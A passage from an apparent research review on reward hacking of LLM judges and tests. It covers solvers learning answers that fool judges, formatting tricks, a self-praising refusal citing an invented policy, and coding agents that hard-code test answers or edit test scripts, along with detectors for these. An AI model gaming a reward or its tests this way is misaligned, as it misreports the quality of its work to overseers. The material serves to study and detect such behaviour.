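| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 43.8% → 55.2% | 74.9% → 63.8% |

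After the solver was trained against one judge, every judge accepted more of its wrong answers. Gemma accepted them about as often as the training judge did, and the largest Qwen judge still accepted three-quarters of them.

Llama is a partial exception. Its discrimination fell from 0.27 to 0.08, but more than half of that fall came from rejecting correct answers that it would previously have accepted. On this seed, training made the solver's wrong answers only a little more convincing to Llama, and made its right answers less convincing.

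### Why requiring three judges to agree did not help

The last row of the table is for a strict rule that accepts an answer only if all three model families accept it. After training, 55% of wrong answers still passed. Llama alone would have accepted 57%, so the other two judges rejected very few of the wrong answers that Llama accepted. These figures come from the most favourable of the three seeds. The average pass rate under the strict rule was 65% across all three, so the other two seeds averaged about 70%, and Llama must have accepted at least that many.

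Zhou explains the failure with a shared signal. Suppose that each wrong answer has some degree of plausibility, *s*, and that judge *i* accepts it with probability qᵢ(s), which never falls as *s* rises. If the judges' verdicts are otherwise independent, the share of wrong answers that all three accept is an average over all values of *s*, and it obeys

E[q₁(s) × q₂(s) × q₃(s)] ≥ E[q₁(s)] × E[q₂(s)] × E[q₃(s)]

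The right-hand side is the rate that fully independent judges would achieve. The panel does worse because its members make their mistakes on the same plausible answers.

In a hypothetical example, half of a solver's wrong answers are plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the rest. Each judge alone accepts 50% of wrong answers. Independent judges would all accept the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time, but these three do so 36.5% of the time. If training then makes every wrong answer plausible, requiring all three judges to accept lets 73% through. A majority vote does worse, going from 50% to 97%, because when only one judge correctly rejects an answer, the other two outvote it. Zhou proves more generally that, under any rule in which an extra vote to accept can never cause a rejection, more plausible wrong answers are at least as likely to pass.

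Zhou describes independence given *s* as the best case for the panel, because any leftover agreement between the judges would make it worse. But judges with really different weaknesses might disagree more often than independence predicts, which would make the panel better. The argument also doesn't show that a panel must end up accepting nearly everything, unless every member accepts nearly all of the most plausible answers. And it doesn't apply to a judge whose verdict rests on something other than plausibility. When the same Qwen model had to write its own answer first, it accepted about 1% of the wrong answers.

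The judges did err together, but after training this accounted for less of the failure than Zhou's phrase "shared blind spot" might suggest. Before training, the panel unanimously accepted 44% of the wrong answers, whereas independent judges with the same individual acceptance rates would have unanimously accepted 24%. After training, the panel accepted 55%, but independent judges would still have accepted 47%, because two of the three judges were by then each accepting more than 90% of wrong answers.

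Shared errors also limit panels that nobody is optimising against. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked them to classify how the two sentences in each pair were related, such as whether one follows from the other. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model. It would have been right about 94% of the time if the models' errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. People disagree about many of the items, so these rates wouldn't carry over to code, where a test can settle disagreements.

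When Zhou used the panel as the reward, training a solver to satisfy all three judges, the share of the solver's wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, with no gain in accuracy. The false-positive rate of a Qwen3-14B judge that had not supplied any reward also rose, from 56% to 85%. Replacing the solver's own judge with Llama alone helped, but the judge still overstated the solver's accuracy by about 40 points, compared with 61 for self-judging on the same number of questions.

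### Choosing among sixteen programs

Zhou's evidence on code comes from the best-of-N experiment described earlier, which involved no training. Qwen3-1.7B chose among sixteen of its own programs for each of 120 LiveCodeBench problems. The gap grew from 20 to 58.8 points (95% interval 51 to 67), while the unit-test pass rate barely moved. With fresh sets of candidates, the gap averaged 54.7 points.

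The judge's acceptance rate for the chosen programs rose from about 47% to 88%, almost entirely because it approved more wrong programs. This happened even though the judge had some ability to tell right programs from wrong ones, with a discrimination of 0.44. A likely explanation is that the solver's successes clustered by problem. If a small model solves a problem on most attempts or on none, sixteen attempts rarely produce a correct program that one attempt would have missed. On the problems it can't solve, the extra attempts only give the judge more chances to approve a wrong program.

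When other models judged the same programs, the gap at sixteen candidates was 37.8 points with Qwen3-8B and 52.2 with Gemma-3-12B. With Llama-3.1-8B it was −10.6 points under a strict prompt and +72.2 under a lenient one, so changing only the prompt made the same model go from understating the solver's success to greatly overstating it.

Requiring agreement worked better on code than on mathematics. Qwen3-1.7B accepted 44.5% of the wrong programs, Gemma 60.0% and Qwen3-8B 25.7%, but only 16.4% were accepted by all three. That is clearly below the rate for the best single judge, though 2.4 times the rate expected if the judges erred independently. Nobody had optimised these programs to satisfy the panel, and the mathematics results suggest that doing so could remove much of the benefit.

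#### People were fooled first

Optimisation has also produced programs that misled human readers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on APPS, a set of programming problems. They had noticed that people usually check a program with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Ten students then judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could write tests and run it.

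The students approved 14.3 percentage points more programs after the model was trained, although the programs' correctness barely changed. The students' false-positive rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9% on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Models trained on the true measure of correctness misled people far less often.

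The persuasive programs were messier than the originals, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Students who couldn't follow the logic relied on their own tests, and the wrong programs often passed all of them. Zhou's language-model judge, by contrast, approved wrong programs that were cleanly structured, probably because it could only read the code, while the students could also run it.

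### A formatting trick that nobody was looking for

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, April 2026) reports a case of judge hacking that was found by accident. The project was training four models with four mixtures of rewards. One of the rewards was GPT-4o's verdict on whether answers to general-knowledge questions matched the correct ones. Nothing unusual happened in 15 of the 16 runs, but in the other, a Qwen3-4B model was trained only on GPT-4o's verdicts, and the share of its answers judged correct on SimpleQA, a factual test it had never trained on, rose from about 5% to about 95% within a few hundred steps of step 400.

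On a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the trained model's answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer or its main words. Su doesn't explain why this sample scored so much lower than the training curve. Five repeated gradings all fell between 32% and 34%, so noise in the judge doesn't explain the excess over 6.7%. The model had started writing headings, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context", some with invented content.

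To test whether formatting caused the approvals, Su asked GPT-4o to restructure each model's answers without changing their substance, then graded them again. The untrained model's score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. Su reports that the hacked model's score barely changed, and attributes this to its answers already having the format the judge favoured. But its SimpleQA score rose by 10 points in this comparison, while its score on the training task fell. When a stronger model did the restructuring, its scores on both tasks fell. The restructuring models may also have raised scores by correcting some answers. Checking the restructured answers against the reference would have separated the effect of corrections from that of formatting.

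Giving the judge a reference answer did not protect it here, nor did it in Zhao and colleagues' tests of near-empty answers. Su later replaced the long grading prompt, which was full of examples and special cases, with a five-line one, and has not seen the problem since. The shorter prompt may be harder to exploit, but the failure had appeared in only one of 16 runs, so its absence since then could also be due to chance.

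### Optimising the prompt instead of the model

Judge hacking doesn't require any change to a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems in which one language model repeatedly rewrites the instructions of another, the agent, and keeps the versions that score best. Most of these systems reviewed contracts and compliance documents. For each clause, a judge compared the agent's explanation with a human reviewer's.

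In one case, the optimising model added an instruction to the agent's prompt to begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of terms that raised the judge's scores. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding faulty clauses. Nobody had told the optimising model that these terms raised scores. It found them by trying changes and keeping those that scored well, and DPO and GRPO apply the same pressure to weights. Because the instruction was in the prompt, an auditor could read it.

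In a second case, which involved code, the weakness was in the software around the judge. The judge rated repositories from 1 to 5, and another model rewrote its instructions to bring the ratings closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning usable ratings, and the software filled in a 3 for each missing one. Because most of the reference scores were near the middle, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken prompt.

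Wahi's results come from single runs with one family of models, and most of the test suites had fewer than 20 cases, so each case could be worth more than five points. Such suites are too coarse to measure a small effect, though a rise of 57 points is hard to attribute to one or two lucky cases. The paper doesn't show how often such failures occur.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Zhou's main judge had little room to reason. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether letting the judge reason for longer helps, using general requests such as writing an essay. These tasks have no hidden check, so the researchers treated the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate those scores, some giving a score at once and others reasoning first, and then used these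 judges to train three solvers for up to 1,200 steps.

Every solver trained against a judge that didn't reason eventually earned close to the maximum score from that judge, while its score from gpt-oss-120b fell. A larger judge delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Solvers trained against the reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters kept earning higher scores from gpt-oss-120b, and these scores rose fastest after 700 to 1,000 steps.

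When the researchers read the answers, they found that a Llama-3.1-8B solver, asked for an essay about habits, had refused to write it. It cited an invented platform policy, added a marker suggesting that the response had ended, and wrote a note praising the refusal as correct. More than 100 other answers followed the same pattern. gpt-oss-120b gave such answers top marks, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick.

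The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a different judge. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this solver's responses to the baseline model's about 90% of the time, which ranked the solver, a small Llama model, above Gemini 2.5. The other two solvers did worse there. A Llama solver trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers did better than all three, by inventing extra requirements that only its own answer met.

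Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning judges are more effective if the aim is a high score from gpt-oss-120b, the model used as a stand-in for the truth. For safety, their result suggests the opposite. When solvers hacked the simpler judges, gpt-oss-120b's scores showed it. The reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning, and the solvers trained against them fooled both the judges and gpt-oss-120b. People discovered this failure only by reading the answers.

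The experiment also shows that a judge's accuracy on fixed answers can reveal little about its value as a reward. For several judges, the table shows their agreement with gpt-oss-120b (Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect) and the score gpt-oss-120b gave the solvers trained against them at the end of training.

| Judge | Agreement | Solvers' final score from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
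| 8B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | High |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | High |
| 4B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 85.1 | Low |

The two 4-billion-parameter judges differ by less than one point in agreement, yet their solvers had opposite results. Judges that used about 40 tokens of reasoning allowed more severe hacking than those that used about 200. Solvers trained with either group scored lower on average than those trained with the judge that used nearly 1,000.

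A solver that refused a programming task and praised its own refusal would fail the first unit test. The more immediate danger for code is the kind of error Zhou describes, a program that runs and looks right but is wrong. None of these reasoning judges was paired with a solver that was learning to write such programs.

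## Predicting which flaw a solver will exploit, and how soon

A judge can have many flaws that a solver never exploits. Training rewards only the answers that the solver writes, so a judge that accepts a lone colon does no harm if the solver never answers with one. Lyu and colleagues turned this observation into a prediction that an auditor can make before training. They call the quantity exposure:

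exposure = responses per training step × share of responses showing the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

Their training runs used 256 responses per step, eight for each of 32 problems. Suppose the solver produces one pattern in 2% of responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. The judge would then reward that pattern about 3.1 times per step (256 × 0.02 × 0.60). A second pattern, produced 1% of the time and accepted 90% of the time, would be rewarded about 2.3 times per step. The solver should therefore exploit the first pattern sooner, but an auditor who tested only the judge would pick the second because the judge accepts it more often.

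The prediction assumes that a solver adopts a pattern after being rewarded for it a roughly fixed number of times, so the solver adopts the most frequently rewarded pattern first.

### Fourteen patterns at three doses

The experiment used 14 response patterns from earlier work on fooling judges. None of the patterns attempts the problem. They include a lone "{", random characters, a fake system notice and a bare claim that the answer is correct. The solver, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote these by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 responses matched any pattern, so even a judge that accepted every pattern would have given fewer than 0.03 rewards per step.

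Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the solver on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of these with the patterns. They trained three versions of the solver, rotating each pattern's share of the examples so that it was 0.3% in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. The rotation varies how often the solver produces a pattern without changing how often a judge accepts it.

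Before training, the researchers tried each pattern on each judge with 471 problems and sampled each solver 4,000 times per set of problems. They then ran 300 steps of GRPO with the judge's verdict as the only reward. The 36 main runs used seven judges, all of which saw the correct answer. A pattern counted as exploited once the rate of accepted wrong answers that used it had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

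The solver exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs, and in all 12 it began with the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of those runs and was the most frequent in only 2. In 5 it was neither. The solver exploited no patterns in the three control runs, where none were planted.

False-positive rate alone was still a good guide to which patterns were at risk. In the main comparison of 24 runs, it ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 93.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure. Exposure had a larger advantage in identifying which pattern was exploited first.

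A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not help predict whether the solver would exploit it. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B classified 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly, yet the solver exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was fine-tuned from was less accurate, at 93.3%, but the solver exploited it in only one run. That model accepted a lone "{" on 13% of problems, far less often than R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B did.

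### Predictions recorded before training

In the main runs, exploitation began at a step close to 280 divided by the exposure. For the two patterns in the example above, it would begin around steps 89 and 119 if each were alone. These estimates are rough. The 90% window for the first pattern runs from step 47 to step 166, and the patterns in the experiment had received between 234 and 804 rewards before exploitation began.

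Lyu and colleagues tested the formula in ten further runs, recording each prediction in advance. Six runs used only two planted patterns, which together made up 3–3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. In two of those six, the judge accepted one pattern 61% of the time and the other 90%, but the solver produced the pattern accepted less often about 2% of the time and the other about 0.5%. As predicted, the solver first exploited the pattern it produced more often.

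In the other four runs, the researchers blocked one pattern by rule, as a developer might after discovering a flaw. Blocking the pattern with the highest false-positive rate did not change which one the solver exploited first. Blocking the pattern the solver had exploited before delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, because the solver exploited another one instead.

The table shows how often each measure identified the first pattern exploited.

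| Runs with exploitation | Exposure | False-positive rate alone | Frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 main runs | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 runs with two patterns | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 runs with one pattern blocked | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The predictions were correct in nine of the ten further runs, and in all nine the timing also fell within the 90% window. But in the six two-pattern runs, exploitation came earlier than predicted, at 62–73% of the predicted step. The winning pattern had become more frequent during training, so its rewards accumulated faster than its starting exposure implied.

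Solvers have taken a similar range of times to exploit biases planted in other judges. According to Gupta and Joshi, the solvers trained by Wang and colleagues began doing so after 68 to 478 steps, and took longer when the bias was less related to the task.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues classed a problem as hard if the untrained solver got it right once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it got it right five to seven times. They compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy. The solver exploited a flaw in 7 of the 12 runs on hard problems and in none of the runs on easy ones. An exposure of 1.92 was enough for a pattern to spread on hard problems, but patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread on easy ones.

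The explanation lies in GRPO's relative scoring, described earlier. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers to a problem, each accepted answer receives an advantage (its score relative to the group) of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and 64% of answers to easy ones. The formula gives advantages of about 1.9 and 0.7 respectively, so each successful exploit counted about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones.

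Rejections count too, because a rejected answer receives a negative advantage. On average, a pattern gains only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the solver's other answers. Its expected advantage is proportional to

(FPR − q) / √(q(1 − q))

For the pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time, the expected advantage is +1.0 on hard problems and about −0.1 on easy ones, so training on easy problems should make it rarer. The pattern accepted 90% of the time would gain on both. Multiplying the expected advantage by the pattern's frequency gives a score that also correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in all 12 main runs and all six two-pattern runs. This score separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did, mainly because it was lower for patterns that stayed flat on easy problems.

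The hard and easy sets also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause. But the mechanism doesn't depend on mathematics, so a programming task that the solver nearly always fails would give the same large advantage to a wrong program that the judge accepts.

#### Later takeovers

The same arithmetic explains why a solver may exploit another pattern after the first. If the judge accepts the first pattern 60% of the time, q rises to about 0.6 once that pattern fills most of each group, and the pattern stops gaining. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time still gains, as long as the solver still produces it.

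Six runs had a second exploited pattern, and in every case it had a higher false-positive rate than the first. In one of these runs, the second pattern's use rose sharply 20 steps after the first's, and it had replaced the first by the end. In another run with the same pair of patterns, the second had already disappeared from the solver's answers, and the first remained. Exposure measured before training therefore can't predict which pattern the solver will be exploiting at the end of a long run.

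#### Patterns that come with better or worse answers

How much exploiting a flaw harms the solver depends on how else the solver's behaviour changes. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) added flaws to an otherwise perfect checker of arithmetic. When the checker rewarded any answer containing "Certainly", the solver put the word at the start of mostly sound working, and its accuracy levelled off below what it reached with a perfect checker. The collapse described earlier, in which the rewarded word was "python", happened because the solver began writing code and inventing the code's output.

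Egashira and colleagues measure a pattern's conditional advantage, the average advantage a perfect checker would give answers containing it. Frequent patterns led to collapse when this value was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare patterns with a negative value became rarer because the solver was also rewarded for correct answers without them. Rare patterns with a positive value could spread along with the correct answers.

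The checker's starting error rate poorly predicted the damage. One version accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the truth on either side, and another accepted them on one side only. The second made fewer errors at the start but did more damage, probably because it pushed the solver's answers consistently too high or too low.

### Whether the judge's ability or its lead sets the pace

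Exposure compares the flaws of one judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* examines why some judges are easier to fool than others. The most important factor may be the judge's ability, or it may be the judge's lead over the solver, which would leave even a good judge vulnerable to an equally good solver. These explanations are hard to tell apart, because a better judge also has a larger lead over any given solver.

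The experiment paired two small Qwen2.5 solvers with judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo-2 families, in 12 combinations. The solvers trained with GRPO on grade-school math. The judges did not see the correct answers, unlike the judges in Lyu and colleagues' study.

Held-out accuracy, averaged across runs, never rose by more than 4 points in any combination, while the judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 combinations where it was recorded. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, acceptance of the smaller solver's answers rose from 57% to 91%. The control described earlier, which rewarded true correctness, links this lack of progress to the judge for the larger solver but not for the smaller one.

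The table shows the results for the smaller solver. AUC, measured before training, is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The fooled fraction is the share of the possible rise in the false-positive rate that had occurred, here averaged over steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | AUC | Starting false-positive rate | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
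| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 0.98 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 43% | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 45% | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 27% | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 28% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 27% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 16% | 0.37 |

Judges with a higher AUC tended to have a lower fooled fraction, with a correlation of −0.69 across all 12 combinations (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family the larger judge did better, but size predicted performance poorly across families, as the three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters show. Even the best judge ended up accepting 47% of wrong answers.

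To test whether a judge's lead over the solver or its own ability determines how soon it is fooled, the study compared combinations in which the less able judge had the larger lead. The 3-billion judge had a larger lead over the smaller solver than the 7-billion judge had over the larger solver, measured either by size or by skill. If the lead set the pace, the 3-billion judge should have taken at least as long to reach a fooled fraction of one half. Instead, it took about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7-billion judge. Another such pair took 19 and 37 steps.

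These comparisons are evidence against the lead being the main cause of pace, but 12 combinations are too few to be sure. The study defines the lead as the judge's AUC minus the solver's accuracy, both converted to log-odds. With only two solvers, the lead is the converted AUC minus one of two constants, so the two measures are bound to be similar. The correlation with the starting step was 0.51 for AUC and 0.15 for the lead, and both intervals included zero. The correlation with depth was −0.69 for AUC and −0.30 for the lead, and the interval for the difference just reached zero.

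AUC also depends on which solver's answers the judge is scoring. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had an AUC of 0.84 on the smaller solver's answers and 0.81 on the larger solver's. The study hardly tested a solver that is clearly better than its judge. The only judge smaller than its solver could solve 58.5% of the problems, close to the solver's 61%.

Evidence from other tasks also suggests that the pace of hacking depends on the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning (2026)* measured how often stronger judges disagreed when a weak judge newly credited an answer with meeting a criterion. On medical questions, that rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for all three sizes of solver tested, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi's review reports no such rise with a stronger judge. In debate experiments cited by *Who Sets the Pace of Judge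 Hacking?*, weakening the judge also made hacking faster.

### One score for all wrong answers

Zhou proposes a simpler warning sign, measured before optimisation:

risk score = FPR × (1 − EM)

EM is again the share of answers that are correct, so the score is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted by the judge. Multiplying the score by the number of responses per step gives the total exposure of all wrong answers. The score can therefore indicate how much wrong work the judge would reward, but not which kind of error the solver will learn.

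The score was about 0.31 for the small model that judged its own LiveCodeBench programs. When Llama-3.1-8B judged its own mathematics answers, it accepted only 13% of the wrong ones, so its score could not exceed 0.13. Training also inflated its acceptance rate less than Qwen's. Zhou reports that the score ranks settings by severity across answer formats and model families.

The risk score predicts less well within a single model family. The table gives Zhou's figures for four sizes of Qwen3 on 128 questions, and the risk score calculated from them.

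| Solver and judge | Starting accuracy | Starting false-positive rate | Risk score | Gap after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.0% | 67.3% | 0.55 | 63.5 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.5% | 65.2% | 0.45 | 60.9 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.0% | 44.1% | 0.30 | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.2% | 60.8% | 0.35 | 53.1 points |

The 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest score and the second-largest gap. Self-play drove the false-positive rate so high at every size that its starting value hardly mattered, and ranking the four models by their share of wrong answers alone would have been more accurate. The first three gaps are too close together for their order to mean much, but the setting that scored 0.30 was clearly no safer than the one that scored 0.45.

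*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* compared the score with other predictors on its first eight combinations. The score's rank correlation with the depth of hacking was 0.88, versus 0.76 for AUC and 0.71 for the starting false-positive rate. Another predictor, based on the scale of the judge's scores, reached 0.95, so the study tested it on three new judges. That predictor put one pair in the wrong order, while AUC ranked all three correctly, which a random ranking would do one time in six.

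The study didn't report the risk score's predictions for the new judges, but they can be calculated from its other figures. All three judges faced the same solver, so the score ranks them by their starting false-positive rates. This gives Llama-3.1-8B a slightly higher risk than OLMo-2-7B, but OLMo was fooled more deeply. An evaluator choosing between these judges for one solver would have done better with AUC than with the risk score, though three judges are too few to show which measure is better in general.

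### Errors that are not on any list

Lyu and colleagues could measure exposure for each of the 14 patterns because they knew the patterns in advance. They designed their detectors to exclude any response with real mathematical work, so an ordinary wrong solution never counts as a pattern. This suits judges that see the correct answer, since they reject most ordinary mistakes, but not judges without a reference, for which ordinary mistakes are the main danger.

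*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* examines 220 answers that fooled the judges and finds no tricks of the kind Lyu and colleagues planted. The first error was a wrong plan in 127 answers, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. The strongest judge accepted an answer that correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

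Much more wrong work also earns a reward when the judge has no reference. In the main runs, Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation of any pattern that earned rewards on less than about 0.75% of responses. In the other study, about 20% of the smaller solver's first answers were wrong but accepted by the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 20% was spread over many different mistakes, and rewarding one mistake may do little to encourage another.

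Sampling can measure this kind of exposure without a list. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) did this for code, with tests instead of a language-model judge as the reward. Before training, Zhang had a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model write 16 programs for each problem, then measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed a much larger set. That share predicted which problems would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

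But the solver didn't exploit the weak tests more as training went on. Programs that passed only the weak tests made up about 15% of rewarded programs throughout the 400 steps. A correct program and a wrong one that pass the same tests earn the same reward, so training doesn't directly favor the wrong one. The wrong programs also varied. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. By contrast, every reward for a lone "{" reinforces the same text.

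Zhou's solver also made varied errors, yet the judge accepted more of them after training. The difference is probably that a gap in a test suite is specific to one problem, while whatever makes an answer persuasive to a judge may work on many. A judge with high exposure to semantic errors is therefore rewarding wrong work, but the solver won't necessarily learn to produce more of it.

Even thousands of samples may contain no examples of a very rare pattern. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* proposes estimating how often such patterns occur by starting the solver off with reasoning that leads towards an exploit, measuring how often the exploit follows, and correcting for how unlikely the solver was to begin that way by itself. This method assumes that the solver reasons about an exploit before using it, which seems less likely for a mistake that looks like honest work.

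Frequency alone may not predict timing across different training set-ups. In *SimHack (2026)*, a study of reinforcement learning on code, solvers that cheated more often at the start did not always reach a 50% cheating rate sooner. SimHack uses a few completed training runs to simulate new ones, with a median error of 11.3% in the predicted step. Its results don't conflict with those of Lyu and colleagues, who compared patterns within a run, because SimHack compares different models and training recipes.

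Nobody has shown that exposure predicts hacking of a language-model judge of code. Lyu and colleagues used one 1.5-billion-parameter solver, mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and patterns they had planted. Planting is partly realistic, since Gupta and Joshi describe models that began to hack after training on another model's reasoning traces, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. But of the 46 studies in their review that trained a solver, 44 used a Qwen model, and few trained solvers had more than 32 billion parameters. Larger solvers may find patterns that no auditor has thought to look for.

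## Detecting cheating in submitted code

Whether a solver gamed its tests is a different question from whether its code is correct. An honest solver can submit incorrect code, and an agent can submit correct code by copying the official fix from the repository's history. When a judge is used to detect cheating, a false positive is therefore an honest submission that it flags, whether or not the code is correct.

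| Method | What it examines | What it flags | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | The program's output on tests the solver never saw | Programs that pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones | Cheats that pass both sets, or that fail even the visible tests |
| File check | The test files before and after the attempt | Any edit or deletion | Expected outputs copied into the solver's own program |
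| Syntax-tree rules | The program's structure, without running it | Constructs on a list | Any trick that nobody has written a rule for |
| Model reading the code | The task and the program, sometimes with the tests | Code that appears to game the tests | Cheating that leaves no mark on the final program |
| Human review | Usually the cases that another method flagged | Cases that the reviewer confirms | Cases that nothing flagged |

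### Three detectors on contest problems

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, November 2025) compared three of these methods with human review. The researchers gave coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. Each agent had ten minutes in a folder containing the problem, a template for the solution, the test cases and the script that ran them. It could read and edit every file. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. The main comparison used Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

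Hard-coding answers to the tests and changing the tests or the testing script both counted as reward hacking. A separate category, "heuristic solutions", covered programs that used some real method but didn't solve the problem in general. One such program searched exhaustively when the input was 3 or less and printed 0 for anything larger, on the guess that most large cases had the answer 0. Claude Code hard-coded tests in 2.1% of its submissions on well-posed problems and gave heuristic solutions in another 20.7%, so its measured rate of cheating depends heavily on whether heuristic solutions are included.

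Nine of the 154 problems were ambiguous. Their tests either accepted only one of several valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. One problem asked for any pair of numbers with a certain property, but for the input 1 the tests accepted only (20250126, 1). A program that solves the problem without hard-coding the answer has almost no chance of printing that pair. Codex hard-coded tests on four of the nine problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. These nine cases were among the 14 reward hacks found in the three agents' 462 submissions. Whether the nine should count as reward hacks is debatable, since Gabor and colleagues concede that correcting a faulty test can be good behaviour in ordinary software work.

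#### Why held-out tests added little

Hidden tests flagged 14 submissions that had passed all the visible ones. Seven were reward hacks and three were heuristic solutions. The other four were genuine attempts that failed because three were too slow for a large test and one missed an edge case. So half the flags were correct, or ten of the 14 if heuristic solutions count as cheating.

The hidden tests also missed seven of the 14 reward hacks. Four passed both the visible and hidden tests. The other three failed even the visible tests, in some cases because the agent had hard-coded only a few of them, so a detector that looks only at successful submissions would never examine them. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every visible and hidden test because the benchmark's tests for that problem were poorly distributed.

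The file check did no better. It found six submissions with tampering, all by Gemini CLI, and none got its score because of it. In one, the agent edited the testing script to remove a time limit. The reviewers classed this as reward hacking, although the submitted program was correct under the original script. In the other five, the agent deleted the test files after its program had passed, apparently to tidy up.

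#### How well the judges did

Gabor and colleagues tested seven language models as judges on the 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, and compared their flags with the human decisions. Each judge received the problem and the final program, but not the tests.

| Judge | False alarms, well-posed problems | Hacks missed, well-posed problems | False alarms, ambiguous problems | Hacks missed, ambiguous problems |
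|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (new) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The paper calls the judges highly effective on well-posed problems, but those problems contained very few real hacks. It gives the total as 12, although each judge's flags and errors add up to 11. Seven of those 11 were on ambiguous problems, which leaves four on well-posed ones. GPT-3.5-turbo missed all four and GPT-5 caught all four, which is enough to separate those two models but not the better judges from one another.

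The human review can't show how many hacks went undetected. Reviewers read 27 submissions, nearly all because some detector had flagged them, and spot-checked a few of the rest. A hack that every judge and both other methods missed would probably count as honest, so the 16.7% miss rate the paper reports for GPT-5 is a lower bound.

Both hacks that GPT-5 missed exploited faulty tests. In one, the tests wrongly expected the answer "3 0" for the input 27, although the problem required positive integers. The agent added a special rule to pass them. Without seeing the tests, GPT-5 could not tell this rule from an honest mistake. GPT-5's false alarms included a program that calculated the right answer and then matched the number of decimal places each test required, which the reviewers considered acceptable formatting.

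These programs are short and solve self-contained problems. Gabor and colleagues note that *ImpossibleBench*, which alters tests so that code can pass them only by cheating, found that judges were substantially worse at detecting cheating on SWE-bench than on LiveCodeBench.

### Tasks built so that cheating can be computed

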